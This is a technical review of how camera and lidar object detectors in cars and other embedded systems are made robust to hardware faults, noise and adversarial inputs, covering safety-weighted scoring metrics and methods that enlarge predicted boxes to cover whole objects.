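# Hardening neural-network object detectors against hardware faults, noise and adversarial inputs in safety-critical embedded systems

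## How embedded object detectors work and what can corrupt them

An object detector finds the objects in an image and assigns each one a class. It outputs a list in which each entry holds a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object. Nearly all modern detectors are neural networks, which compute their output through long chains of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations, called weights, come from training on images that people have labelled. Cars, drones, trains and spacecraft run such networks on small on-board computers, and other software brakes or steers based on the detector's output.

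A detector can miss a real object (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false positive). Any detector makes some of both errors, even on a clear day with a fault-free chip. Hardening a detector means limiting the extra errors it makes when something corrupts the image, the scene in front of the camera, or the chip.

### One frame, from shutter to steering

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura et al., 2026) describes a driving computer that Sony Honda Mobility and Honda developed for production cars. Its camera delivers a frame every 33 ms, and the software that processes the frames runs once every 100 ms. The system takes 296 ms on average from the opening of the shutter to a finished driving plan, against a design budget of 350 ms. The plan is therefore always based on a slightly old image, and a car at 50 km/h travels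 about four metres during the delay.

Preprocessing first resizes the frame to the resolution the network expects and rescales the pixel values. This step already discards information. *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) uses a small robot with a 1280 × 720 camera and networks trained on 256 × 256 images. An object 50 pixels wide in the camera frame is about 10 pixels wide when it reaches the network.

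*Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (El Zeinaty, Hamidouche et al., 2025) divides the network into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone turns pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where patterns such as edges, wheels or limbs occur. It is usually a stack of convolutional layers, each of which slides small grids of weights across its input. The neck merges feature maps of different resolutions so that the detector can handle both a near truck and a distant cyclist. The head converts the merged maps into boxes and class scores.

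An object detector produces far more boxes than there are objects. YOLO26 is a 2026 member of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the most widely used family of real-time detectors. For an image 640 pixels on a side, its developer Ultralytics reports 8,400 candidate boxes, one for each cell of three grids (80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20). Each candidate has four coordinates and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, the detector outputs about 700,000 numbers per frame, nearly all of them for empty background.

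Two steps reduce the number of candidate boxes. A confidence threshold first discards every candidate with a low score. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then takes the most confident remaining box, deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next remaining box until it has processed them all. Because both steps are hard cut-offs, a small change can push a real pedestrian's score below the threshold, and a spurious box with a high score can cause NMS to delete the correct box it overlaps.

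Detectors can work without NMS. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added a second head and made it the default. It is trained to produce exactly one box per object, returns at most 300 boxes, and needs only the confidence threshold. According to its current documentation, Ultralytics has gone back to NMS because the conventional head is slightly more accurate. The export tools for several embedded chips, including Google's Edge TPU, fall back to the conventional head anyway, so NMS will probably be part of embedded detectors for some time.

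The detector's output list describes a single frame. A tracker links boxes across frames into objects with a position and a velocity, and it can bridge short gaps in detection. If it waits for three consecutive detections before reporting an object, it removes false detections that last only one frame, but it also reports every real pedestrian two frames late. Because of this smoothing, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) pay special attention in *Hardware faults that matter* to whether a wrong output persists from frame to frame.

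The motion planner comes last and chooses the vehicle's path from the tracked objects. In the Sony Honda system, this path consists of 50 points spaced 0.1 seconds apart, covering the next five seconds. In normal operation, however, the car follows a trajectory that a parallel pipeline computes directly from features inside the perception network rather than from the object list. The conventional pipeline checks that trajectory against the route and the traffic rules. Both pipelines share the sensors and the early layers of the network, so a bad image or a fault in those layers can affect both.

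### Families of detectors

The pipeline above is that of a one-stage detector. Early one-stage designs such as YOLO and SSD predict classes and boxes across the whole image in a single pass. They are popular on small computers because they are fast.

Faster R-CNN is the best-known two-stage detector. One part of the network proposes regions that probably contain an object, and another part classifies each region and refines its bounding box. Focusing on promising regions has traditionally made detection more accurate but slower.

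Transformer detectors are based on a design called DETR. They start from a fixed number of "object queries", vectors of numbers that gather information from the whole image through attention, which weights each part of the image by its relevance to the query. Each query produces either one box or "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one query, which discourages duplicate boxes, so the network does not need NMS.

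Convolutional and transformer detectors are merging. The September 2026 revision of the review *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) reports that the small versions of the new YOLO27 are convolutional, while the medium and large ones use a transformer decoder. If a hardware fault corrupts a value in a convolutional layer, the error spreads to neighbouring positions first, whereas attention can carry it across the whole image in one layer.

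### Scoring the boxes

To decide whether a predicted box is right, evaluators compare it with the ground truth, the human-made label that records which objects are in the image and where. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. Each box covers 4,000 pixels. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 3,000/5,000 = 0.6. At the common threshold of 0.5, this counts as a true positive. If the predicted box were another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU would drop to 2,000/6,000, about 0.33. The box would then no longer match the pedestrian,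 and the evaluator would record two errors, a false positive for the predicted box and a false negative for the pedestrian.

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's results on a whole test set in one number. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, describes the standard calculation. For one class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by confidence and matches them to the ground truth. After each box in the ranking, the evaluator computes the precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after a smoothing step that gives each recall level the highest precision found at that level or any higher one.

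For example, a detector might make three predictions for two pedestrians. In order of decreasing confidence, the predictions are right, wrong and right. Precision is then 1 for the first half of the recall axis and 2/3 for the second half, so the AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

AP50 is the average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The mean over all classes is mAP, and the COCO version, as defined in NeuroBench's *COCO mAP*, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. These scores work well for comparing fault-free detectors but poorly for assessing hardware faults, because they pool objects from all images and so don't show in how many frames a fault corrupted the detections.

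### What "embedded" imposes

Driving software typically updates its view of the road 10 to 12 times a second, which leaves 80 to 100 ms for all the steps from perception to planning. *Mozart* (2025), a chip-design study, allots the detector 33 ms of that, or 10 ms under a stricter deadline.

In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that a system that brakes for pedestrians must meet its deadline on every frame, not just on average, and they show that this is hard to guarantee on a graphics processor. They ran one fixed test network for 100,000 frames on a Jetson Orin NX, an embedded NVIDIA module, and in the worst run the slowest frame took 4.4 times as long as the median. Their own system, which maps occupied space in 3D instead of drawing boxes, has a watchdog that republishes the previous result with a "stale" flag whenever a frame is late. A pedestrian who first appears during the late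 frame is absent from that output, so lateness alone can cause a false negative even if every computed value is correct.

Defences must also fit within the time limit. The obvious way to catch a chip error is to run the network twice and compare the outputs, which takes roughly twice the time or twice the hardware.

Power and memory vary widely across embedded hardware. The smallest devices are microcontrollers with less than 1 MB of memory. The circuit board in *FALCON* draws up to 6.6 W while it runs the network, and the full six-camera version takes about 1.3 seconds per frame on it, which is far too slow for driving. At the high end, Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, lists 128 GB of memory within a 130 W power limit.

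Designers save on all of these through quantisation, which stores the network's numbers in fewer bits. Training normally uses 32-bit floating point (FP32), and embedded chips often compute with 8-bit integers (INT8). A value $a$ becomes

$$q(a)=\mathrm{round}(a/s),\ \text{limited to the range } -128 \text{ to } 127,$$

where the scale $s$ is the size of one step. A single scale has to serve many values, and outliers make that awkward. In one layer of the network that Que and colleagues deployed, 99.9% of the values lay below 6 but the largest was 206.6. A scale wide enough for the largest left most values with only about five distinct levels. The remedy was to cut everything off at 32 before choosing the scale, which sacrifices the rare large values to give the common ones a finer grid.

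The detector's arithmetic runs on an accelerator. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many parallel arithmetic units for general use. A neural processing unit (NPU) is built mainly for neural-network arithmetic, often with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass intermediate results to neighbouring units. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the designer can configure after manufacture. Errors travel through such hardware in ways that are often not well understood, according to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), which studies an 8-bit systolic array for that reason.

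Protection against errors is patchy. The main tool is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory controller detect when a stored value has changed. NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)* specifies 2 bytes of ECC for every 32 bytes of data on the Thor generation. The hardware corrects one flipped bit and detects two. A double error triggers a system reset, after which the computer stops using the bad page of memory. The reset keeps the wrong value out of the calculation, but the computer is unavailable while it restarts.

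Not every device has error-correcting code (ECC) memory. Within the Jetson AGX Orin series, only the industrial module supports ECC for its main memory, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Do Jeston series have error correction code (ECC)?* The newer Jetson T5000 also supports it, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Series Modules Datasheet* (2025). Support doesn't mean ECC is always on. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code* lists it as on by default in the automotive platform's production safety builds and off in non-safety and development builds. One reason to leave it off used to be the memory and bandwidth it took up. On an older automotive generation, it used an eighth of the memory and 10 to 12% of the bandwidth under heavy load, according to NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform*.

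Even when ECC protects all of a chip's memory, it does not cover transient faults in the computing or control logic, as Baek, Chen and colleagues note in *FT-DeepNets*, so the chip can read two correct numbers from memory and still multiply them wrongly.

### Where corruption enters

Rain, fog, darkness, glare, motion blur, a dirty lens and failing pixels alter the image before the network receives it. Unlike with adversarial inputs, nobody chooses them for their effect on the detector, so engineers can treat them as random and estimate how often each occurs. But they are not all independent from frame to frame. Electronic noise differs in every frame, while fog may last for hours and a scratch remains until someone replaces the lens.

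Unlike hardware faults and noise, adversarial inputs are chosen by an attacker. The best-known example is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a detector err. Other attacks interfere with the sensor, for example by shining light into the lens. Estimating how often such inputs occur by chance is of little use, because an attacker looks for the rare input that a random test would almost never hit. The effect may last for a single frame, as with a flash of light, or for as long as a poster stays in view. Hardware self-tests don't detect these attacks because the camera and chip are still working correctly.

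Hardware faults change the numbers inside the computer but leave the scene and the image intact. A soft error is a temporary change to one or more bits, often caused by a radiation particle, that does no lasting damage. A permanent fault is a lasting defect, which researchers model as a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Either can affect a stored parameter (a weight fault) or an intermediate value (a neuron fault). Faults occur at random places and times, unless an attacker has found a way to cause the bit flips.

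How long the damage lasts depends on what the fault hits. A soft error in an intermediate value normally disappears when the next frame overwrites it, while a stuck bit can affect frame after frame. In their experiments, Qutub and colleagues remove every soft error after one image, in both weights and intermediate values. On a real computer, an error may last longer because a flipped weight in unprotected memory stays wrong until it is reloaded, which may not happen before the next restart. The tracker can't be relied on to smooth out the resulting errors, since every frame is processed with the same wrong weight.

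## From a safety requirement to a condition on the detector's output

"Do not hit anything" is a requirement on the whole vehicle, so engineers cannot check it from the detector's bounding boxes alone. A detector can miss a parked car 200 metres away without consequence, but cause a crash by placing the box around a cyclist a metre off. Engineers need to decide which output errors are dangerous before they can say whether a flipped bit or a dirty lens makes a detector unsafe. That depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, how quickly it reacts and how much room its planner leaves around each box.

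### The critical area

Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, wrote an early specification of this kind at the car supplier DENSO. It applies to PIXOR, a detector that finds cars in the measurements of a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and draws their boxes on a map seen from above. The specification has three parts:

- S1 defines a critical area, the region near the vehicle in which a missed or badly placed object is an immediate danger.
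- S2 requires the detector to find every object in that area, with a box that deviates from the ground truth by no more than a fixed tolerance.
- S3 asks for reasonable performance outside the area but sets no hard limits there.

Under this specification, a network that may miss even one car in the critical area is unacceptable, no matter how tight its boxes are on average or how high its average precision is. Cheng proposes to demonstrate S2 on the training data, so separate tests are needed to check whether it also holds in new scenes.

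How large the area should be depends on the vehicle, and Cheng names maximum braking force as one factor. The simplest estimate is the stopping distance

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the time until the brakes take effect and $a$ the deceleration. Take a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s². It travels 6.9 m before it starts to brake and 16.1 m while braking, 23 m in all. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the distance grows to 31 m. At 100 km/h on a dry road it is 78 m.

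In a first experiment, Cheng used an area reaching 30 m ahead and 15 m to each side. With the dry-road figures above, a car can stop within 30 m from speeds up to about 58 km/h. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also uses a stopping distance as the point by which detection must succeed. For a car approaching a stop sign at 25 mph (40 km/h), this distance is 19 m. When a person partly blocked the sign in a real-world trial, detection came too late for the car to stay in a safe state.

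Stopping distance is enough only for objects that stand still in the vehicle's path. The car in the example needs 2.8 s to stop. In that time a pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers 8.4 m, so the area has to extend well beyond the sides of the lane. An oncoming car that keeps driving at 50 km/h covers 39 m, so the detector would have to find it at 62 m.

A fixed boundary is therefore always somewhat arbitrary. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, gives the example of a pedestrian whom a test excludes for being too far from the road, but who may be running towards the intersection. One remedy is to calculate the danger separately for each person. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, compute all the positions that the vehicle and a pedestrian could reach, and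 take the earliest time at which the two sets overlap. A slow car can reach so few positions that a pedestrian right beside it did not count as critical under this measure, so they added a term for distance and gave it half the weight of the collision term.

### What counts as a detection

For each cell of its map, PIXOR outputs a confidence $p$ and six numbers $o_2,\dots,o_7$ that describe the position, size and direction of a car. Cheng's condition for a car in the critical area is

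$$p > \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad |o_k - g_k| \le \delta_k \ \text{ for } k = 2,\dots,7,$$

where $\alpha$ is the confidence threshold, $g_k$ are the true values from the label and $\delta_k$ are the tolerances. Any labelled scene either meets this condition or does not, which makes S2 testable.

The tolerances come from the motion planner. Suppose it keeps every path at least 0.5 m from each box. If a box ends 0.3 m short of the real car's side, a path along the edge of this buffer still misses the car by 0.2 m. If the box ends 0.7 m short, a path that the planner treats as clear can hit the car. The buffer's width limits how far short a box can safely fall, so a wider buffer permits a less accurate detector.

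Tests that match boxes by general-purpose thresholds can reject detections that are adequate for safety and accept dangerous ones. Hoss gives the example of a detector that finds only the rear end of a long truck. The overlap with the true box is small, so a common threshold yields both a false negative and a false positive, although the rear end is the part that matters for the car behind. Conversely, a box in the right place counts as a true positive even if the estimated velocity is dangerously wrong.

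S2 also applies to each frame separately, whereas accidents usually take several bad frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The study still treats every miss in the region of interest as hazardous. This is strict, but a more lenient rule needs an assumption about how misses cluster. If a detector missed the car in 10% of frames, independently each time, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. This figure does not hold if the misses share a cause, such as fog or a flipped weight that stays in memory, which can affect all 14 frames.

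### Misses and false alarms

S2 limits only false negatives. Cheng treats false positives as a performance matter, but only for automated driving from level 3 upwards on the SAE automation scale, where the system does the driving. At level 2, which covers driver assistance, Cheng reverses the priorities. The driver has ultimate control and can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but if the system brakes hard for no reason, it may cause a rear-end collision. For automatic emergency braking, false alarms are therefore the safety matter and misses are less critical.

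This division is slightly too simple, since a car without a human driver can be hit from behind just as easily. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that false alarms can also last, with a phantom object that stayed about 20 m ahead of a car for 19 seconds in a tracker's output. At 50 km/h, 20 m is less than the 23 m stopping distance calculated above, so a planner that relies on the tracker would brake hard. The paper rates false alarms by the needless reduction in speed and misses by the braking they would later require, both in physical units.

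A limit on misses also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector could otherwise satisfy it by reporting objects everywhere. Cheng's training procedure does penalise phantom cars, but the specification sets no maximum for them. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, measure safety by a weighted recall, which falls when the detector misses dangerous objects, and reliability by a separate weighted precision, which falls when phantoms would interrupt the drive. In their experiments on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, precision was typically zero once the weighted recall reached 1, so a requirement of no misses at all would have left the car hardly able to move.

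### Scoring how well a box covers an object

Cheng's condition is either met or not, but engineers want a graded score to compare detectors or measure how much a fault has degraded one. Intersection over union (IoU) is graded, but it doesn't distinguish between errors in different directions. A box that places a car one metre too far away can have the same IoU as one that places it a metre too near, even though the first error is more dangerous.

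Strict containment requires the predicted box to enclose the whole true box. This condition is simple and conservative, but it rejects boxes that fall short only at the far end of a car, where no collision is imminent.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, relax it to what matters from the vehicle's position. Their "uncompromising spatial constraints" require the prediction to cover the object completely as seen from the vehicle, and to be no farther away than the object along the sides that face the vehicle. The graded version multiplies two terms:

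$$\mathrm{USC} = \frac{|P' \cap G'|}{|G'|} \times \left(\prod_{i} \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert}{\max(\lVert p_i\rVert, \lVert g_i\rVert)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $P'$ and $G'$ are the predicted and true boxes projected onto the image plane, so the left term is the share of the object's visible area that the prediction covers. The right term compares distances in the top-down view. It uses three points of each box: the nearest point to the vehicle and the left-most and right-most corners as seen from the vehicle. Their distances from the vehicle are $\lVert p_i\rVert$ for the predicted box and $\lVert g_i\rVert$ for the true box. Each term is at most 1.

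The table gives the scores of three wrong boxes for a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide. The car is straight ahead, with its rear bumper 10 m away. All three boxes have the correct height, and the sensor is lower than the car's roof.

| Predicted box | IoU | Contains the true box? | USC | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m too near | 0.60 | no | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1 m too far | 0.60 | no | 0.75 | 0.55 |
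| 2 m too large on each of the four sides | 0.16 | yes | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The last row shows that scores based on coverage don't penalize oversized boxes. The box is 5.8 m wide and blocks more than a whole lane, but it passes strict containment and gets a perfect USC. A detector that drew such boxes around everything would score as safe but make the car stop at every parked vehicle. Cheng's tolerances avoid this because they limit errors in both directions. Methods that enlarge boxes on purpose, the subject of the next section, must keep the enlargement small for the same reason.

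Liao and colleagues deal with the problem by averaging USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard score that combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. A later paper by Liao, Cheng and colleagues, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), also uses EC-IoU, a modified IoU that gives more weight to the parts of the true box nearest the vehicle. EC-IoU still counts the full area of the prediction, so oversized boxes score lower. The table uses a weight that falls with the square of the distance, one of the two settings the paper uses in training.

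The choice of score changes which detector looks best. In the original study, Liao and colleagues found that for objects within 10 m, the camera detector PGD beat its predecessor FCOS3D on average precision and NDS but had a lower USC.

### Weighting objects by danger

Coverage scores rate the boxes of objects that the detector has found. A second family of scores is concerned with which objects it misses. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object three values between 0 and 1: one for its current distance from the vehicle, one for how close it will come if both keep their velocities, and one for how soon. Each value has the form $1-(x/x_{\max})^2$ and is zero beyond the limit $x_{\max}$. They combine into a weight

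$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t).$$

An object's weight depends on the choice of the three limits. A car that is 15 m away and will pass at a distance of 9 m in 4 seconds has a weight of 0.97 with limits of 20 m, 20 m and 8 s. With limits of 15 m, 5 m and 4 s, its weight is 0, so missing it does not lower the detector's score. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 combinations of limits on nine detectors. The ranking differed from the ranking by average precision for 567 to 1,425 of the combinations, depending on how strictly they matched boxes to objects. They recommend choosing the limits from the requirements of the application. That is sensible, but a manufacturer who chose the limits after seeing the results could often make a preferred detector rank first.

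Another flaw in their weighted recall is that it can equal 1, a perfect score, even when the detector misses objects. It divides the total weight of the detected objects, calculated from their predicted positions and speeds, by the total true weight of all objects. Suppose two cars each have a true weight of 0.5. If the detector misses one and places the other so close that its predicted weight is 1, the recall is 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

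Other scores account for the harm that a collision would do. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues presented at a conference in 2020 and which was posted online in December 2025, multiplies a detector's score for a frame by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. In one street scene with nine objects, the detector found five and reported no phantoms, so its precision was 100%, but its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist on a collision course. The intermediate factors have no empirical basis. Volk and colleagues divided the range into steps and avoided stricter values because the score would then drop too fast to distinguish the classes.

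In December 2025 the same research group published a successor, which Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, base partly on accident statistics. It scores lane detection as well as object detection. For objects, each one has a criticality $c_i$, which depends mainly on the time to a collision or near miss, and a missed object has a weight $w_i$ equal to its criticality times the severity of the possible collision. Detected objects have $w_i = 0$. With the worst case first, the score is

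$$S_{\mathrm{obj}} = 1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+\sum_{i\ge 2} w_i}{16c_0+4c_1+\sum_{i\ge 2} c_i}.$$

The factors 16 and 4 keep many harmless detections from outweighing one dangerous miss. If three objects have criticalities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the detector misses only the first, with a severity of 0.8, the score is about 0.3. For the same output, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall but ignores danger, is 0.8.

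Gamerdinger and colleagues show the same contrast in a simulated scene where a car approaches an intersection and the detector misses another car coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two cars get closer, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. A statistical sensor model, not a real detector, produced the misses, so the scene shows how the formula behaves but not how often such misses occur.

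The object formula does not include false positives, so a detector loses no points for reporting objects that aren't there. For pedestrians, the severity term depends on the vehicle's speed and the person's age. At 50 km/h, the published formulas give a severity of 0.64 for a 40-year-old and 0.72 for a 70-year-old. This follows injury statistics, but whether a detector should lose more points for missing an older person is an ethical question. The criticality term is also unsettled. EPSM assigns the maximum to any pedestrian within about 5 to 6 m at walking speed, while *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes another measure, based on the uncertainty of pedestrians' movements.

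These scores measure the quality of a detector's output, whatever caused its errors. Qutub and colleagues isolate the effect of a hardware fault with a separate metric, IVMOD, which a later section explains.

### Whether the scores predict collisions

A safety score for detectors is useful only if vehicles crash less when they use detectors that do better on it. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with 16 lidar detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. They kept the tracker and planner fixed, drove 36 routes with each detector and compared the number of collisions with the scores. The absolute correlation with collisions was 0.903 for ordinary average precision, 0.907 for the nuScenes detection score (NDS) and 0.955 for a version of average precision that gives nearby objects more weight.

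The same weighting made average precision a worse predictor of the overall driving score, which also rewards finishing the route. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weighting favours defensive driving. The trade-off between misses and false alarms therefore also appears at the level of the whole vehicle. Scores based on how far detection errors shift the planned path correlated less strongly with collisions than average precision did, at 0.77 and 0.65, which is surprising because they seem closest to the driving task. All the results depend on a single planner, and another might react to different errors.

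Liao and colleagues ran a narrower test of USC. A simulated car with automatic emergency braking drove to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path, 100 times for each of 12 detectors. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for the average of USC and NDS. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because ten of the 12 detectors were fine-tuned versions of the same network. The test also counted only collisions, so needless braking did not count against a detector.

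Liao and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing cause and effect. They added EC-IoU to the training objective of SparseDrive, a network that performs both detection and planning, and left the other objectives unchanged. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though NDS, the standard score, dropped from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who selected networks by NDS would therefore have kept the version that collided more often.

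Even a high correlation only helps to rank detectors, and does not establish which score is good enough for road use. In the original USC paper, Liao and colleagues leave deriving such a threshold to future work.

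## Making predicted boxes cover the whole object

Boxes that don't cover the whole object can lead to collisions, and the simplest remedy is to enlarge every box before the planner uses it. The size of the margin and the guarantee it provides depend on what engineers know about the detector's errors: a limit on each of its outputs, a minimum IoU, or only a record of past mistakes.

### Training to a tolerance

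Cheng starts with a PIXOR detector trained in the ordinary way, freezes its backbone and attaches two separate heads. One is a copy of the original head that keeps only the outputs for the non-critical area. The other covers the critical area, and Cheng trains it further with a new loss. Because the heads share no weights, this extra training leaves detections outside the critical area unchanged.

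An ordinary loss reaches zero only when the output matches the label exactly, which practically never happens. Cheng's loss reaches zero as soon as every output is within its tolerance. For a grid cell at the centre of a labelled car, it is

$$\max(\alpha-p,\,0)+\sum_{k=2}^{7}\max(|o_k-g_k|-\delta_k,\,0),$$

where, as before, $p$ is the confidence, $\alpha$ the threshold, $o_k$ the outputs, $g_k$ the labels and $\delta_k$ the tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.01, an error of 0.008 adds nothing and an error of 0.013 adds 0.003. In a cell without a car, the confidence has to stay below $\alpha$. (The distance function printed in the paper is not zero inside the tolerance interval, but the accompanying PyTorch code is, and the formula above follows the code.)

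Zero loss on the whole training set means that the detector found every labelled car in the critical area and drew an acceptable box around it, as requirement S2 specifies. Cheng reports that some PIXOR networks had zero loss with all tolerances at 0.01 after ordinary training alone. That would be surprisingly accurate, placing cars within a centimetre of their labels on a grid of 40-centimetre cells. Cheng doesn't say how many scenes this result covers and reports no test on new ones.

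### From tolerances to centimetres

A box within the tolerances can still leave part of the car uncovered. Cheng's Lemma 1 gives an enlargement that rules this out by adding up the worst effects of errors in position, size and direction. PIXOR outputs the position as two offsets, the direction as a cosine and a sine, and the width and length as base-10 logarithms. If the predicted box has length $l$ and width $w$, each end has to move outwards by $d+d_l$ and each side by $d+d_w$, where

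$$d=\sqrt{\delta_4^2+\delta_5^2},$$

$$d_l=\max_{|\varphi|\le\kappa}\tfrac12\left(10^{\delta_7}l\cos\varphi+10^{\delta_6}w\sin\varphi-l\right),$$

$$d_w=\max_{|\varphi|\le\kappa}\tfrac12\left(10^{\delta_6}w\cos\varphi+10^{\delta_7}l\sin\varphi-w\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest error in direction that the tolerances for the cosine and sine allow.

For a predicted box of 4.5 m by 1.8 m with all tolerances at 0.01, the position can be off by 1 cm along each axis, or 1.4 cm diagonally. A difference of 0.01 in a base-10 logarithm corresponds to a factor of 1.023, so the real car may be up to 4.60 m long and 1.84 m wide. The direction can be off by 0.8 degrees, which affects the width most because a slight turn of a long car swings its ends sideways.

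| Source of error | Added at each end | Added on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.4 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Size | 5.2 cm | 2.1 cm |
| Direction | 1.3 cm | 3.3 cm |
| Total | 7.9 cm | 6.8 cm |

The required enlargement grows quickly with the tolerances. With all of them at 0.1, the same calculation gives 86 cm at each end and 76 cm on each side. A planner that keeps 0.5 m away from every box can compensate for the 8 cm without any enlargement, but not for the 86 cm.

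Cheng also suggests enlarging every predicted box by a fixed amount, calculated for the largest expected vehicle. For a vehicle of 6 m by 2.5 m and tolerances of 0.01, this is about 10 cm at each end and 9 cm on each side. The system then has to check while driving that no predicted box exceeds the assumed size.

### Keeping the box that covers the car

PIXOR's cells are so small that up to 20 of them can detect the same car. Lemma 1 applies to the box from the cell at the car's centre, but non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, whichever cell it comes from. Suppose the central cell detects the car with a confidence of 0.89 and its enlarged box contains the whole car, while a neighbouring cell detects the same car with a confidence of 0.92 but its box ends 30 cm short. Non-maximum suppression deletes the box that contains the whole car and passes the short one to the planner.

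Cheng replaces this step in the critical area with non-max-inclusion, which merges overlapping boxes instead of choosing between them:

1. Discard every box with a confidence below the threshold, and sort the rest from most to least confident.
2. Take the first box and collect all the others that overlap it heavily.
3. Replace this group with one box that contains all its members.
4. Repeat with the remaining boxes until none are left.

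Every box above the threshold either stays in the final list or is replaced by a larger one, so the list always includes a box that covers the car.

Merging can enlarge boxes too much. On KITTI, a public set of recorded street scenes, some merged boxes were 60% wider and 30% longer than the original prediction. For a car of 4.5 m by 1.8 m, that adds 54 cm on each side and 68 cm at each end, far more than the enlargement from Lemma 1. If two rows of parked cars are 3.5 m apart, the apparent gap shrinks to 2.4 m. A car 1.8 m wide with a buffer of 0.5 m on each side needs 2.8 m, so it would stop even though it could safely drive through.

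Part of this growth occurs because Cheng's prototype repeatedly lengthens the box by 5% and widens it by 10% until all the other boxes fit inside. Five steps make the box 28% longer and 61% wider, even if the other boxes stick out in only one direction. Computing the smallest enclosing box directly would take less computation.

Merging also suits a top-down map better than a camera image, because two cars never occupy the same spot on the map. In an image, one pedestrian can stand in front of another, and their boxes may overlap so much that non-max-inclusion merges them into one.

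### An enlargement based on IoU

Lemma 1 needs a tolerance for every output, while most detectors come only with IoU scores. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved how much enlargement a minimum IoU requires. Their theorem applies to boxes in a camera image whose sides are horizontal and vertical. If the IoU of the predicted and true boxes is at least $a$, then multiplying the predicted box's width and height by

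$$k=\frac{2-a}{a}$$

while keeping its centre fixed always covers the true box.

The proof starts with the overlap of the two boxes. The area they cover together is at least as large as the true box, so the overlap fills at least a fraction $a$ of the true box. The true box can therefore be at most $1/a$ times as wide as the overlap, and it reaches this limit only if the true box and the overlap have the same height.

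The overlap needs the most enlargement when it is flush against one side of the true box, because all the missing width is then on the other side. If the overlap has width $x$, its half-width must grow from $x/2$ to $x/2+x(1/a-1)$, a factor of $2/a-1=(2-a)/a$. The same argument applies to the height. The predicted box contains the overlap and still does after both grow by the same factor, so the enlarged prediction also covers the true box.

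A smaller factor would not always cover the whole object. Suppose the detector sees a car 1.8 m wide from behind and draws a box that has the right height but covers only the car's left half. The IoU is 0.5, so $k$ is 3. Scaling widens the box from 0.9 m to 2.7 m, which is just enough to reach the car's right edge, but the box then also covers 0.9 m of empty road on the left.

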